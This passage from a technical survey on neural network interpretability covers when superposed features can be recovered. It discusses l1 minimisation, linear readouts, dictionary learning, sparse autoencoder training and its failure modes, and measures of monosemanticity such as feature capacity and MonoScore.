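
Feature directions in a trained network are not Gaussian either. Donoho and Tanner tested whether the Gaussian thresholds hold for other matrices by solving 2,948,000 optimisation problems with eight other kinds, including random rows of Fourier and Hadamard matrices. The thresholds closely matched the Gaussian ones, and the differences that statistical tests detected shrank as the problems grew. However, all these matrices have some built-in randomness or near-orthogonality, and Donoho and Tanner could not say which matrices behave this way in general. Training produces directions arranged in clusters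 and circles, and these experiments do not show that such a W has the same threshold.

### Noise and non-negative features

In a real layer h = Wf holds only approximately, so the decoder has to tolerate some error, for example by solving

minimise ½‖h − Wf‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The training loss of an SAE has the same form, but an SAE computes f in a single pass instead of minimising separately for each h. Under restricted isometry, the error in f is at most a constant times the size of the noise. Exact recoverability can hold even when that constant is large, as in the earlier example of two directions with cosine 0.99. The drawback of a measure that ignores stretching is that it detects whether two hidden vectors coincide but not how close they are.

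Recovery is easier when features are never negative, because the decoder can require f ≥ 0 and fewer kernel vectors can then make it fail. An alternative f + v must also be non-negative, so v can be negative only where f is positive. With three directions at 120° and f = (1, 1, 0), the alternatives are f + t(1, 1, 1). The third entry requires t ≥ 0, and any t > 0 increases the sum, so the decoder recovers f exactly. A plain ReLU readout returned each active feature at half its correct value on this input. Similarly, two features with directions 1 and −1 on one neuron are recoverable at k = 1 if their values are non-negative, but not if they can have either sign. Donoho and Tanner find a higher threshold for non-negative features at every m/d. At m/d = ¼ it is about 0.365, or 93 active features for m = 256.

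### The width that a linear readout needs

ℓ1 minimisation solves a new optimisation problem for every hidden vector. A linear readout applies the same matrix each time. Garg and colleagues ask how much wider the layer must be to make this possible. They consider the smallest m for which some W and some m × d matrix B of probe vectors satisfy

|(BᵀWf)ᵢ − fᵢ| < ε for every feature i and every k-sparse f with values in [−1, 1]

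For fixed ε, they prove that a width m of order k² log d is sufficient, and that m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) if ε > √(5k³/d). Shi and colleagues restate the lower bound for ε below ½, k at most of order log d, and sufficiently large d. Sparse optimisation needs a width of order only k log(d/k), so a linear readout needs a width larger by nearly a factor of k.

The upper bound comes from choosing random directions with entries ±1/√m and setting B = W. With about 4(log d)/μ² neurons, every overlap is below μ with positive probability, and setting μ = ε/k keeps the total cross-talk below ε. For a million features (d = 10⁶) with ten active (k = 10) and ε = ½, this construction needs about 22,000 neurons, whereas ℓ1 minimisation would recover most such inputs from a few hundred.

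The proof of the lower bound studies the matrix BᵀW, whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of feature j on the reading of feature i. Showing that some feature directions overlap would not be enough, because B can differ from W. The diagonal entries of BᵀW must be within ε of 1, and its rank is at most m. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every group of d/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain two features where at least one affects the reading of the other by more than ε/k.

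Let the features be the points of a graph, with an edge connecting each such pair. Every group of that size contains a connected pair, so Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many edges. Some row of BᵀW therefore has at least 2k large off-diagonal entries, and at least k of these have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active with value 1, their effects add up to more than ε, although the feature being read is inactive. This contradicts the assumed accuracy.

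A neuron in the next layer can also apply a bias and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that this doesn't change the lower bound when features take only the values 0 and 1, k < √d, and the readout must detect every feature correctly on every k-sparse input. The bound doesn't apply to the ReLU decoder that read two rare features from one neuron, because that decoder is accurate on average but fails when both features are active.

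### Which decoder matters

The next layer applies linear maps and simple nonlinearities to the hidden vector and does not run an optimiser. If the aim is to explain what a network computes, features that can only be recovered with a lot of computation may therefore be irrelevant, as Bricken and colleagues feared. An analyst who wants to know what information a layer contains has no reason to exclude them. Information that the next layer cannot extract in one step might still affect the output later.

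The boundary between the two is also somewhat blurred, because a standard algorithm for the noisy ℓ1 problem repeats a linear map followed by a threshold, and each repetition has the form of a network layer. Several layers could in principle approximate sparse optimisation, though Garg and colleagues leave open how powerful two-layer decoders are. The next layer also does not have to extract every feature. It has far fewer neurons than there are features, so it cannot extract them all one by one, and it may need good accuracy only on common inputs.

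For a training objective, the choice of decoder is easier than this debate suggests, because accurate linear readability implies ℓ1-recoverability. Suppose that a linear readout has error below ε on every k-sparse f with values in [−1, 1]. In each row of BᵀW, the k largest off-diagonal entries then have absolute values that sum to less than ε, and all the others are below ε/k. Let v be a nonzero kernel vector and vᵢ its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of the equation BᵀWv = 0 gives

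(1 − ε)|vᵢ| ≤ ε|vᵢ| + (ε/k)‖v‖₁

so k entries of v hold at most a share ε/(1 − 2ε) of the norm. This is below ½ when ε < ¼, and the null space property follows. A network whose features are linearly readable to this accuracy therefore serves both the next layer and an analyst with an optimiser. The objection is the cost in width. A layer that is too narrow for linear readability at the sparsity level of its data would have to drop features, and there ℓ1-recoverability is the more realistic target.

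### Certifying recoverability

ℓ1-recoverability is a surrogate closer to the goal than coherence. It is precise, and a good value means by definition that a specified method recovers f. The main practical difficulty is computing it.

Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing αₖ for a given W and k is NP-hard. The constant equals 1 exactly when some nonzero kernel vector has at most k nonzero entries, which means that some set of at most k directions is linearly dependent. To show that finding such a set is hard, they build a matrix from an arbitrary graph, with one column per edge. The matrix has a small dependent set of columns exactly when the graph has a clique (a set of mutually connected vertices) of a given size, and deciding whether a graph has such a clique is NP-complete. They prove a similar result for the constants in the restricted isometry property.

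The proof concerns whether αₖ < 1, but recovery depends on whether αₖ < ½, and Tillmann and Pfetsch left open how hard that is to decide. Hardness in general also does not rule out fast methods for particular matrices, and for any fixed k the time grows only polynomially with the size of W. In practice, the computation can still take too long. A linear program finds the largest share that a kernel vector can hold on one set S with one choice of signs, but with d = 1024 and k = 9 there are about 10²⁴ such programs.

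A training loss therefore needs a proxy, and probe vectors supply one. For any matrix B, let η be the largest absolute entry of I − BᵀW, where I is the identity matrix. If Wv = 0, then v = (I − BᵀW)v, so no entry of v exceeds η‖v‖₁. Any k entries hold at most a share kη, and the layer is ℓ1-recoverable whenever

k < 1/(2η)

Choosing B = W/(1 + μ) gives η = μ/(1 + μ) and reproduces the coherence guarantee, so the best B gives a guarantee at least as strong. For fixed W, finding the best B is a linear program, and during training gradient descent could adjust B and W together. Unlike μ, the best η does not change when the network stretches the hidden space, and an extra neuron that responds equally to all features cannot make it worse.

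This proxy has the same limit as coherence, though, because BᵀW has rank at most m, so the argument behind the Welch bound applies to it too. For m = 256 and d = 1024, no choice of W and B guarantees recovery of more than 9 active features, although typical inputs to a random layer of that size are recoverable with several times as many. Minimising η could therefore reduce task performance to obtain a worst-case guarantee that is unnecessary for the actual data, for instance by separating features that never occur together.

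The alternative is to measure typical recovery directly. One could draw sparse vectors f that resemble the data, compute h = Wf, run a fixed number of steps of an ℓ1 solver, and penalise the error in the recovered f. Every step is differentiable almost everywhere, so the penalty has a usable gradient. A low penalty does not guarantee recovery for vectors outside the sample, and the penalty depends on the solver and on the assumed distribution of f. Like η, it requires knowing W.

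## Recovering features when the directions are unknown

The decoders described so far all use W, which is unknown for a real network. Estimating W from hidden vectors can fail even if the layer is ℓ1-recoverable, because success also depends on which features occur together, how often each occurs and which algorithm the analyst uses.

### When sparse data determine W

Suppose each input has only one active feature. Each hidden vector is then a multiple of one feature direction, so the data lie on d lines through the origin. Any other set of d directions that explains the data with one active feature per input must have a direction along each line, so it equals W apart from order, length and sign. With two active features per input, the data lie on planes, each spanned by two feature directions, and the feature directions lie along the lines where these planes meet.

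*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves the general case. The proof requires that no two different k-sparse vectors f produce the same h. Every layer that is ℓ1-recoverable at level k meets this condition, since otherwise each of the two vectors would need a smaller ℓ1 norm than the other. Under this condition and with enough samples, any method that reproduces the data exactly, using d directions and at most k of them per input, has found W up to order and scale.

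The proof works by counting samples. Let T be the number of possible sets of k features, and take kT samples from each set. A rival dictionary also has T sets of k directions, so at least k of the samples from each true set must share a set in the rival dictionary. Those k samples span the same subspace as the true directions in their set. Hillar and Sommer then show that if the subspaces match for every set, the individual directions match too.

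This takes kT² samples, or about 10⁴⁴ for d = 1024 and k = 9. If the feature values are random, k + 1 samples per set are enough, but the total is still about 3 × 10²². Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion hidden vectors. These sample counts are sufficient, and real data may determine W with far fewer, but there must be some variety in which features occur together. If two features always occur together and their values vary independently, their contributions fill part of a plane, and other pairs of directions in that plane explain them equally well, however much data of the same kind is added.

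The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows d. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* drops this assumption. It shows that, under conditions on sparsity, overlap and co-occurrence, any other dictionary that meets the same conditions either nearly matches W or splits some of the true features into several directions that add up to the original.

### Where incoherence comes in

A uniqueness guarantee does not provide a method for finding W. One could compute every f from W, or W from every f by least squares, but both are unknown at the start. Classical methods guess one and then alternate between estimating the two, which can fail badly if the initial guess is poor.

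Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, avoid the initial guess by grouping the samples first. For two hidden vectors h = Wf and h′ = Wf′, the inner product is

h · h′ = Σ fₚ f′_q (wₚ · w_q), summed over all p and q

If the two samples have no active feature in common, every nonzero term contains an overlap between different directions, which is at most μ. If they share feature p, the sum also contains fₚf′ₚ, which does not shrink with μ. When μ is small, a large inner product indicates a shared feature. The algorithm connects all such pairs in a graph and looks for overlapping clusters, one for each feature. The samples in the cluster for feature i vary most along wᵢ, so their main axis of variation gives an estimate of wᵢ, which further steps refine.

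The algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds W for k up to a constant times the smaller of d^(2/5) and 1/(μ log m), where μ is the largest cosine (the paper's definition differs by a factor √m). When W is known, the coherence guarantee for ℓ1 minimisation covers k < ½(1 + 1/μ), so not knowing W reduces the largest guaranteed k by little more than a logarithmic factor, unless d^(2/5) is the smaller limit. The number of samples needed grows like (d²/k²) log d + dk² log d. For d = 1024 and k = 9 this is roughly 700,000, times an unspecified constant.

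The assumptions about the data are strong. Nonzero feature values must average zero, must not be too small and must be independent given which features are active. Each feature must be active with a probability of order k/d, which rules out features that are much rarer than the rest. Any three features may occur together at most a constant factor more often than they would by chance. A second theorem allows more co-occurrence, but k can grow only as the fourth root of the number of features or dimensions. Language models fit these assumptions poorly, because their features differ greatly in frequency and most accounts treat the feature values as non-negative.

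Comparing samples relies on incoherence, a stricter condition than recovery with a known W requires. In the earlier example, one extra neuron raised all cosines to about 0.9 without making the features less recoverable. The comparison would fail there unless the analyst noticed and removed that neuron, because samples with no feature in common could also have large inner products. Arora and colleagues left open whether restricted isometry, the weaker condition on groups of directions, could replace incoherence in their result.

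### One training step of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates the directions and the values together, by gradient descent. In symbols, its latents z and its reconstruction ĥ are

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz

Here b contains one bias for each latent, and the columns Dⱼ of D estimate the feature directions. Many versions also subtract a learned constant from h and add it back at the end. The standard objective is the average over the data of

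½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

Training usually keeps the columns of D at length 1. Otherwise it could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Let r = h − Dz be the part of h that the SAE misses, eⱼ the row of E for latent j, and η the step size. For each active latent, a step of gradient descent on one input makes the changes

Dⱼ ← Dⱼ + η zⱼ r

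eⱼ ← eⱼ + η (Dⱼ · r − λ) h

bⱼ ← bⱼ + η (Dⱼ · r − λ)

and then rescales Dⱼ to length 1.

For example, suppose the only active feature has direction (1, 0) and value 1, so h = (1, 0). There are two latents, with D₁ = e₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and D₂ = e₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), zero biases, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The encoder computes 0.8 and −0.6, and the ReLU leaves z = (0.8, 0). The reconstruction is (0.64, 0.48), so r = (0.36, −0.48). The step moves D₁ to (0.944, 0.408), which becomes (0.92, 0.40) after rescaling, and the cosine between D₁ and the true direction rises from 0.80 to 0.92. Only the penalty changes the encoder, because D₁ · r = 0. It lowers the first entry of e₁ to 0.75 and the first latent's bias to −0.05.

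Latent 2 does not change, because a latent that outputs zero has no gradient. A latent that outputs zero on every input stays "dead". The penalty also makes the latents too small. Even if D₁ were exactly (1, 0), the objective ½(1 − z₁)² + 0.1z₁ would be lowest at z₁ = 0.9. Top-K SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest latents on each input.

### What the best SAE recovers

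An SAE can find all the right directions and still return the wrong values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with E = Dᵀ, no biases and no penalty, for independent, non-negative features. It shows that D = W minimises the reconstruction error if the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy models. The latents are then ReLU(WᵀWf), which is the same ReLU readout as before and has the same interference. For three directions at 120° to each other and f = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the SAE's latents are (0.3, 0, 0).

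The SAE is only partly responsible for this error. All three features are active and the kernel of W contains (1, 1, 1), so no decoder could recover f = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) unless the network itself changed. A non-negative ℓ1 solver would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which at least identifies the two strongest features and preserves the difference between them. The encoder causes the error on inputs such as f = (1, 1, 0), which that solver recovers exactly.

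Cui and colleagues show that the SAE recovers f exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where hardly any input has more than one active feature, provided that no two directions have a positive overlap. Real data are far from this limit. For only 1% of the inputs with any active features to have more than one, the average input must contain about 0.02 active features, whereas SAEs for language models often use dozens or hundreds of latents per input. The overlap condition is also restrictive, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy it.

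Leaving out the sparsity penalty also matters, because an SAE with 2m latents can then reconstruct every hidden vector perfectly without finding any features. It can use one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values, and the difference between them recovers the neuron's value because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Cui and colleagues prove that D = W is the only optimum under extreme sparsity when the SAE has exactly d latents, but this result cannot extend to ReLU SAEs with 2m or more latents. In practice, SAEs usually have many more than 2m latents, so we can infer little about W from a low reconstruction error unless something also keeps the latents sparse.

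### Where training gets stuck

Gradient descent may not reach the best SAE. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies the loss of SAEs and related tools, again under extreme sparsity. Its simplest example has two features and two latents, and only the larger latent is active on each input. If latent 1 responds more strongly to both features, latent 2 is dead. The best D₁ is then a weighted average of w₁ and w₂, and a small change to the encoder does not change which latent is active. Gradient descent stops at this spurious local minimum, where one latent represents both features. Tang and colleagues show that such minima also exist with more features.

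Low coherence makes this trap shallower but does not remove it. Suppose two equally common features have value 1 and cosine c ≥ 0 between their directions. When one latent represents both as well as it can, their squared errors add up to 1 − c. To escape, latent 1 would have to stop representing one of the features, which raises the total to about 1 before latent 2 can represent it. The error must therefore rise tenfold if c = 0.9 and not at all if c = 0. Even at c = 0, however, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent does not move. The two features of a perfectly incoherent layer can thus end up in one latent, although a linear readout with the right directions would separate them exactly.

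Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which gives dead latents new weights during training. According to the analysis, this can help because a large jump can take the SAE out of a minimum that small steps cannot leave.

### Replacing the encoder

An SAE can fail because D is wrong or because the encoder computes the wrong feature values even though D is good. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to separate these causes. They generated feature vectors with a few active values between 0 and 1, multiplied them by a random W and withheld some combinations of features from training. They then kept the trained SAE's D but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver for the noisy ℓ1 problem, to compute f for each input. They compared this with FISTA using the true W, and with classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running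 FISTA and updating the directions.

The score in the table is the average correlation between true and recovered feature values after matching each latent to a feature, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. Each input in the experiments had ten active features.

| Source of the directions | Source of the values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True W | FISTA | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations |
| SAE | SAE encoder | mostly 0.15 to 0.4 |
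| SAE | FISTA | mostly 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Classical dictionary learning | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, but about 0.3 with 10,000 features |

With the true W, the score was still at least 0.83 on combinations absent from training, so the features were recoverable. A better solver barely helped when it had to use the SAE's directions. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning found directions with an average cosine above 0.9 to the true ones, while most SAEs did worse. With 5000 features, the average cosine stayed between about 0.2 and 0.35 for both methods. At that size, a Top-K SAE activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of them matched active features.

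Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the learned directions are the bottleneck. The evidence supports the view that they are the larger problem, but the encoder also contributes. FISTA with a better-tuned penalty raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5000 features. Results for Top-K SAEs with 100 features are inconsistent, with a score of about 0.87 in one experiment and between 0.35 and 0.45 in another.

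The collapse at larger sizes may be largely due to a shortage of data. These runs used 5000 training samples, so with 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature occurred only about five times. In an experiment with 100 features, the score of classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1000. The SAEs in that experiment did not benefit in the same way, and one type got worse as the training set grew to 100,000 samples.

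The SAE directions were still useful as a starting point. Classical dictionary learning reached a score of 0.94 within five rounds when it started from the directions of a Top-K SAE with 100 features, compared with about fifty rounds from a random start.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on hidden vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using eight text classification tasks. Classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with features from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with features from a Top-K SAE and 95.6% with the hidden vectors themselves. These accuracies measure how useful the features are for classification, but not whether their directions are correct, because the true directions are unknown.

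### An algorithm with a guarantee

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proposes training SAEs with Group Bias Adaptation, which controls how often each latent is active instead of using a sparsity penalty. At regular intervals, the algorithm lowers the bias of any latent that is active more often than its group's target frequency and raises the bias of any latent that is almost never active, which can revive dead ones. The groups have different targets, from 10% down to 0.1% of inputs by default, so that some latents can specialise in common features and others in rare ones.

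The recovery theorem covers a simpler version with one group, a fixed bias, random Gaussian feature directions and latents that do not influence each other during training. With high probability, for every feature, at least one latent reaches a cosine similarity close to 1 with that feature's direction after a bounded number of steps. The theorem assumes that each input has at most a small, fixed number of active features. It also assumes that every feature is about as common as the most common one, up to logarithmic factors, and that its values are often large enough to stand out.

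Features must also rarely occur together. For every pair, the share of one feature's occurrences that also contain the other must be well below 1/√d, where d is the number of features. This threshold is about 3% for 1,024 features and 0.1% for a million, and pairs such as "Beatles" and the band members' surnames almost certainly exceed it. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the recovery rate fell sharply as the share approached 1/√256, or about 6%. The condition therefore seems to reflect a real limit of the one-group algorithm as well as making the proof easier.

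The theorem requires far more latents than the algorithm seems to need. With 256 features, three of them active and equally strong, the width condition is roughly a million latents, ignoring lower-order terms, but the simulation used 2048. One reason for the gap is that the proof leaves out interactions between latents. In an ordinary SAE, once a latent reconstructs a feature, that feature disappears from r, so other latents are less likely to learn it again.

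*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* presents its theorem as the first guarantee of this kind for SAE training. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (2021) had already shown that, when features are active in groups, gradient descent moves the weights of a related autoencoder closer to the weights that generated the data.

The full algorithm also ran on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 66,000 latents. At the same sparsity, it reconstructed hidden vectors about as well as a Top-K SAE and better than an SAE with an ℓ1 penalty. Its latents were more consistent across three random seeds than those of the Top-K SAE, but less consistent than those of the ℓ1 SAE in three of four comparisons. Consistency is a reasonable check when the true directions are unknown, although several runs could make the same mistake, such as merging two features that usually occur together.

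### Changing the tool or changing the network

Group Bias Adaptation, resampling and the penalties on D described earlier change the SAE but not h. Regularising the network changes the weights that produce h, and therefore W, f or both. A better SAE may approximate the existing directions more closely, but it cannot restore information that the layer has lost.

Cui and colleagues give a formula that illustrates the difference. If D = W and a = f − ReLU(WᵀWf) is the error in the recovered features, then the SAE's reconstruction error minus its squared error in recovering f is the average of

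aᵀ(WᵀW − I)a

The SAE cannot change W, so they propose giving less weight in its loss to neurons that mix many features. Training the network could instead bring WᵀW closer to the identity, though it cannot equal the identity when d exceeds m.

The experiments with random W show why ℓ1-recoverability is too narrow a training goal. The features in those layers could be recovered almost perfectly when W was known, but the usual tools failed to find W. Training only for recovery with a known W could produce more networks with the same problem. The theorems on unknown directions suggest that training should also aim for sparser features, lower coherence, more balanced feature frequencies and weaker dependence between features.

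Coherence is the easiest of these to influence, because it is a property of the weights. The number of active features depends on the input and on which features the network represents. Making neurons sparse does not necessarily make features sparse. How often features occur and how strongly they depend on each other come largely from the data. No training method can stop "Christmas" from occurring near "December", but a network could represent two inseparable properties as one feature, or drop a rare feature that the task does not require. It could also represent only the part of "Christmas" that "December" does not predict. This would reduce the dependence, but the resulting feature might be harder to describe.

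Dependence and coherence also tend to make the same features hard to recover. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, the related words whose directions overlapped also occur together. A coherence penalty could pull such directions apart, but the features would still occur together, so an SAE might still merge them.

One could train the network directly for SAE performance by adding the SAE's loss to its training objective and letting the gradient pass through h into the network. But the network could then lower the loss without becoming more interpretable. For example, if it halved all its hidden vectors and the SAE halved its latents to match, the reconstruction error would fall to a quarter and the penalty to a half. Normalising h prevents this, but the network could still lower the loss by representing fewer features. In a toy model, one can check for that by comparing D with W.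 In a language model, a lower SAE loss could mean that the features have become easier to find or that some have been lost, and task performance only partly shows which.

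## Monosemanticity: one unit, one feature

If each neuron responded to a single feature, an analyst would not need an SAE, because the neuron's value would give the feature's value directly. Monosemanticity is the most intuitive and the strictest of the three surrogates, and in its exact form it implies the other two.

### The exact definition

Each row of W belongs to one neuron and lists how strongly each feature drives it. A neuron is monosemantic if its row has at most one nonzero entry, and a layer is monosemantic if every row does. One feature may still drive several neurons. We assume that every column of W has at least one nonzero entry, so the layer ignores no feature.

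In a monosemantic layer all feature directions are at right angles. The inner product of two columns multiplies their entries in each row and adds up the results. Every row contains at most one nonzero entry, so every product is zero. It follows that μ = 0. Nonzero vectors at right angles are also linearly independent, so Wf = h has only one solution, which projection finds:

fᵢ = (wᵢ · h)/‖wᵢ‖²

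This works for every f, however many features are active, so the layer is ℓ1-recoverable at every level k. Monosemanticity thus implies zero coherence, which in turn implies that every f is recoverable.

Neither implication works in reverse. The earlier 45° rotation is a counterexample to the first. With w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), coherence is still zero, but neuron 1 computes 0.71(f₁ − f₂), so it outputs zero whenever the two values are equal. A counterexample to the second is w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0.9, 0.44, 0), whose cosine is 0.9. These directions are linearly independent, so every f can be recovered using f₂ = h₂/0.44 and f₁ = h₁ − 0.9f₂. The third neuron is unused, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the high coherence.

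A monosemantic layer cannot be in superposition. Each of its m rows has at most one nonzero entry, and each of its d columns needs at least one, so d ≤ m. A layer with more features than neurons can still be partly monosemantic, but this leaves more features per neuron for the remaining neurons to represent. For example, if m = 256, d = 1024 and half the neurons are monosemantic, those 128 neurons respond to at most 128 features, so the other 128 must represent at least 896. The Welch bound for 896 directions in 128 dimensions is 0.082, compared with 0.054 for the whole layer. Monosemanticity and low coherence therefore conflict in superposition, because each additional monosemantic neuron raises the lower limit on μ.

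### Does the neuron basis matter?

Monosemanticity is the only one of the three surrogates that depends on the choice of axes. This is easier to justify in a layer with a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes the network's computation depend on the axes too. It is harder to justify for the vectors that pass between the layers of a language model, where no such operation singles out individual neurons.

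*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides evidence that neurons are a meaningful basis in trained language models. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Some of the transcoder latents in the study closely matched a single neuron in both their encoder and decoder weights. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these latents accounted for 58% of all latent activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were also more likely than other latents to reappear after training from another random seed. In a transcoder with 32,000 latents, about 7,600 of the 8,100 that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with about 2,200 of the other 24,000.

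The exact definition is too strict for such networks because trained weights are almost never exactly zero, and a feature with a small weight may be unable to activate the neuron on its own. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and 0.1 for features 1 and 2, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and a bias of −0.2. Feature 2 contributes at most 0.1, which can't overcome the bias alone, so the neuron's ReLU output is zero unless feature 1 is active.

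Thresholds of this kind also make monosemantic latents possible when the layer is in superposition. Before the ReLU, the latents of an SAE are EWf + b, where EW has rank at most m. If every feature had a latent and every row of EW had at most one nonzero entry, the rank would be d. So when d exceeds m, some latents must receive cross-talk, which the biases and the ReLU have to remove. They can do this for sparse inputs but not for all inputs, because different inputs can have the same h and therefore the same latents.

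### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a graded measure called feature capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², summed over all j, including j = i

Capacity is 1 if wᵢ is at right angles to all the other directions, and it decreases as wᵢ overlaps more with them. A feature that the layer does not represent (wᵢ = 0) has capacity 0 by convention. The capacities add up to at most m, so we can think of Cᵢ as the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the share of the variance of the reading wᵢ · h that comes from feature i.

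For three directions at 120° in the plane, each capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the capacities sum to 2, the number of dimensions. The table compares this layer with the earlier examples.

| Feature directions | All neurons monosemantic? | μ | Recoverable | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, along the neuron axes | Yes | 0 | Every f | 1 |
| Two, rotated by 45° | No | 0 | Every f | 1 |
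| Two with cosine 0.9, in three dimensions | No | 0.9 | Every f | 0.55 |
| Three at 120°, in two dimensions | No | 0.5 | Only k = 1 | 0.67 |

Capacity is the same in the first two rows because it measures overlap, not alignment with neurons. In the last two rows, the layer with lower capacity is better for recovery, since features with capacity 0.55 are always recoverable and those with capacity 0.67 are not always. When all directions have length 1, the frame potential is the sum of 1/Cᵢ, so neither measure distinguishes evenly spread directions from duplicated ones. For example, four copies of 256 perpendicular directions give every feature a capacity of ¼, as 1024 evenly spread directions would.

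Capacity also doesn't determine how polysemantic the neurons have to be. If d = 2m and every capacity is ½, the features may form m pairs of opposite directions, with each pair at right angles to the rest. Some rotation then makes each neuron respond to only two features. The directions may instead spread over the whole space as a single large tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues note that neurons in such an arrangement respond to many features at once, and no rotation changes this.

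Computing capacity requires W. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the amount of superposition from an SAE's latents instead. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over a dataset, their effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and F/m is the number of effective features per neuron. Four equally active latents give F = 4. In toy models the estimate correlated with the known answer at 0.94. However, F gives little weight to rare features. If one of the four latents accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F falls to about 2.6, although there are still four features to recover. And like capacity, F/m does not identify which neurons, if any, are monosemantic.

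### MonoScore

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a measure that requires neither W nor a list of features. It assumes that a monosemantic unit responds to inputs that resemble one another. Let aₙ be the unit's activation on image n, rescaled so that its smallest value in the dataset becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. A separate vision model turns each image into a vector uₙ of length 1, such that similar images get similar vectors. MonoScore is the average similarity between two images, with more weight on pairs to which the unit responds strongly:

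MonoScore = Σ aₙaₚ(uₙ · uₚ) / Σ aₙaₚ, where both sums run over all pairs n < p

This version comes from *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The formula printed in the original paper divides by the number of pairs instead. Under that formula, a unit active on 1% of the images could score at most about 0.0001, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's reported scores of up to 1.

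Comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of images, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a shortcut. Let A be the sum of the activations, B the sum of their squares, and U the sum of the vectors aₙuₙ. Because each uₙ has length 1, ‖U‖² equals B plus twice the numerator, and A² equals B plus twice the denominator. Therefore

MonoScore = (‖U‖² − B)/(A² − B)

Computing A, B and U takes only one pass over the images. For 65,536 images, this reduced the computing time on one GPU from 1516 to 1.2 seconds, which makes the score fast enough to compute during training.

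To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar. The majority of three answers agreed with MonoScore on 79% of 1000 questions. Agreement was 93.5% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, barely better than guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. MonoScore is good at separating very clean units from very mixed ones but gives little information about small improvements. Participants also saw only the top images, whereas the score uses all of them.

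A unit can score low for reasons other than polysemanticity. Suppose that two pictures of parrots have similarity 0.9, as do two pictures of rulers, while a parrot and a ruler have similarity 0.1. A unit that responds equally to many pictures of parrots and the same number of rulers scores about 0.5. A unit for a single broad property, such as "outdoors", could get the same score because outdoor scenes vary so much. If only a tenth of the pictures that the parrot-and-ruler unit responds to show rulers, its score is 0.76, and an analyst could easily miss the second meaning.

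Rescaling the activations causes another problem when a neuron's values spread evenly around zero. A typical value then becomes about ½, so ordinary images dominate the average and the score approaches the similarity of two random images, whatever the neuron's strongest responses have in common. This, rather than a difference in meaning, probably explains part of the large gap between neurons and SAE latents in the vision model CLIP, where the best neuron in each layer tested scored 0.01 and the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.

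MonoScore also depends on the vision model that supplies the vectors uₙ, as Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge. If that model doesn't represent some property, a unit that tracks the property perfectly can look incoherent.

### Automated explanation scores

For text, researchers often use a language model to judge units. The model sees the inputs that activate a unit most and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers then test whether the description predicts the unit's activity. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does this by having a model use the description to write some sentences that should strongly activate the unit and others that should not. The network is then run on both sets to check the prediction.

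This procedure requires no feature directions or human labels, but a description can be accurate without being simple. A list of the four unrelated kinds of text that activate Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic neuron would describe it well and might get a high score. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* deliberately builds such descriptions by describing several components of a neuron separately and then combining the results. A monosemantic unit can also score badly if the language model has no good words for its feature. An explanation score therefore measures how well a language model can describe a unit, which may be what an analyst wants, but not whether the unit responds to only one feature.

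### Strong and weak activations

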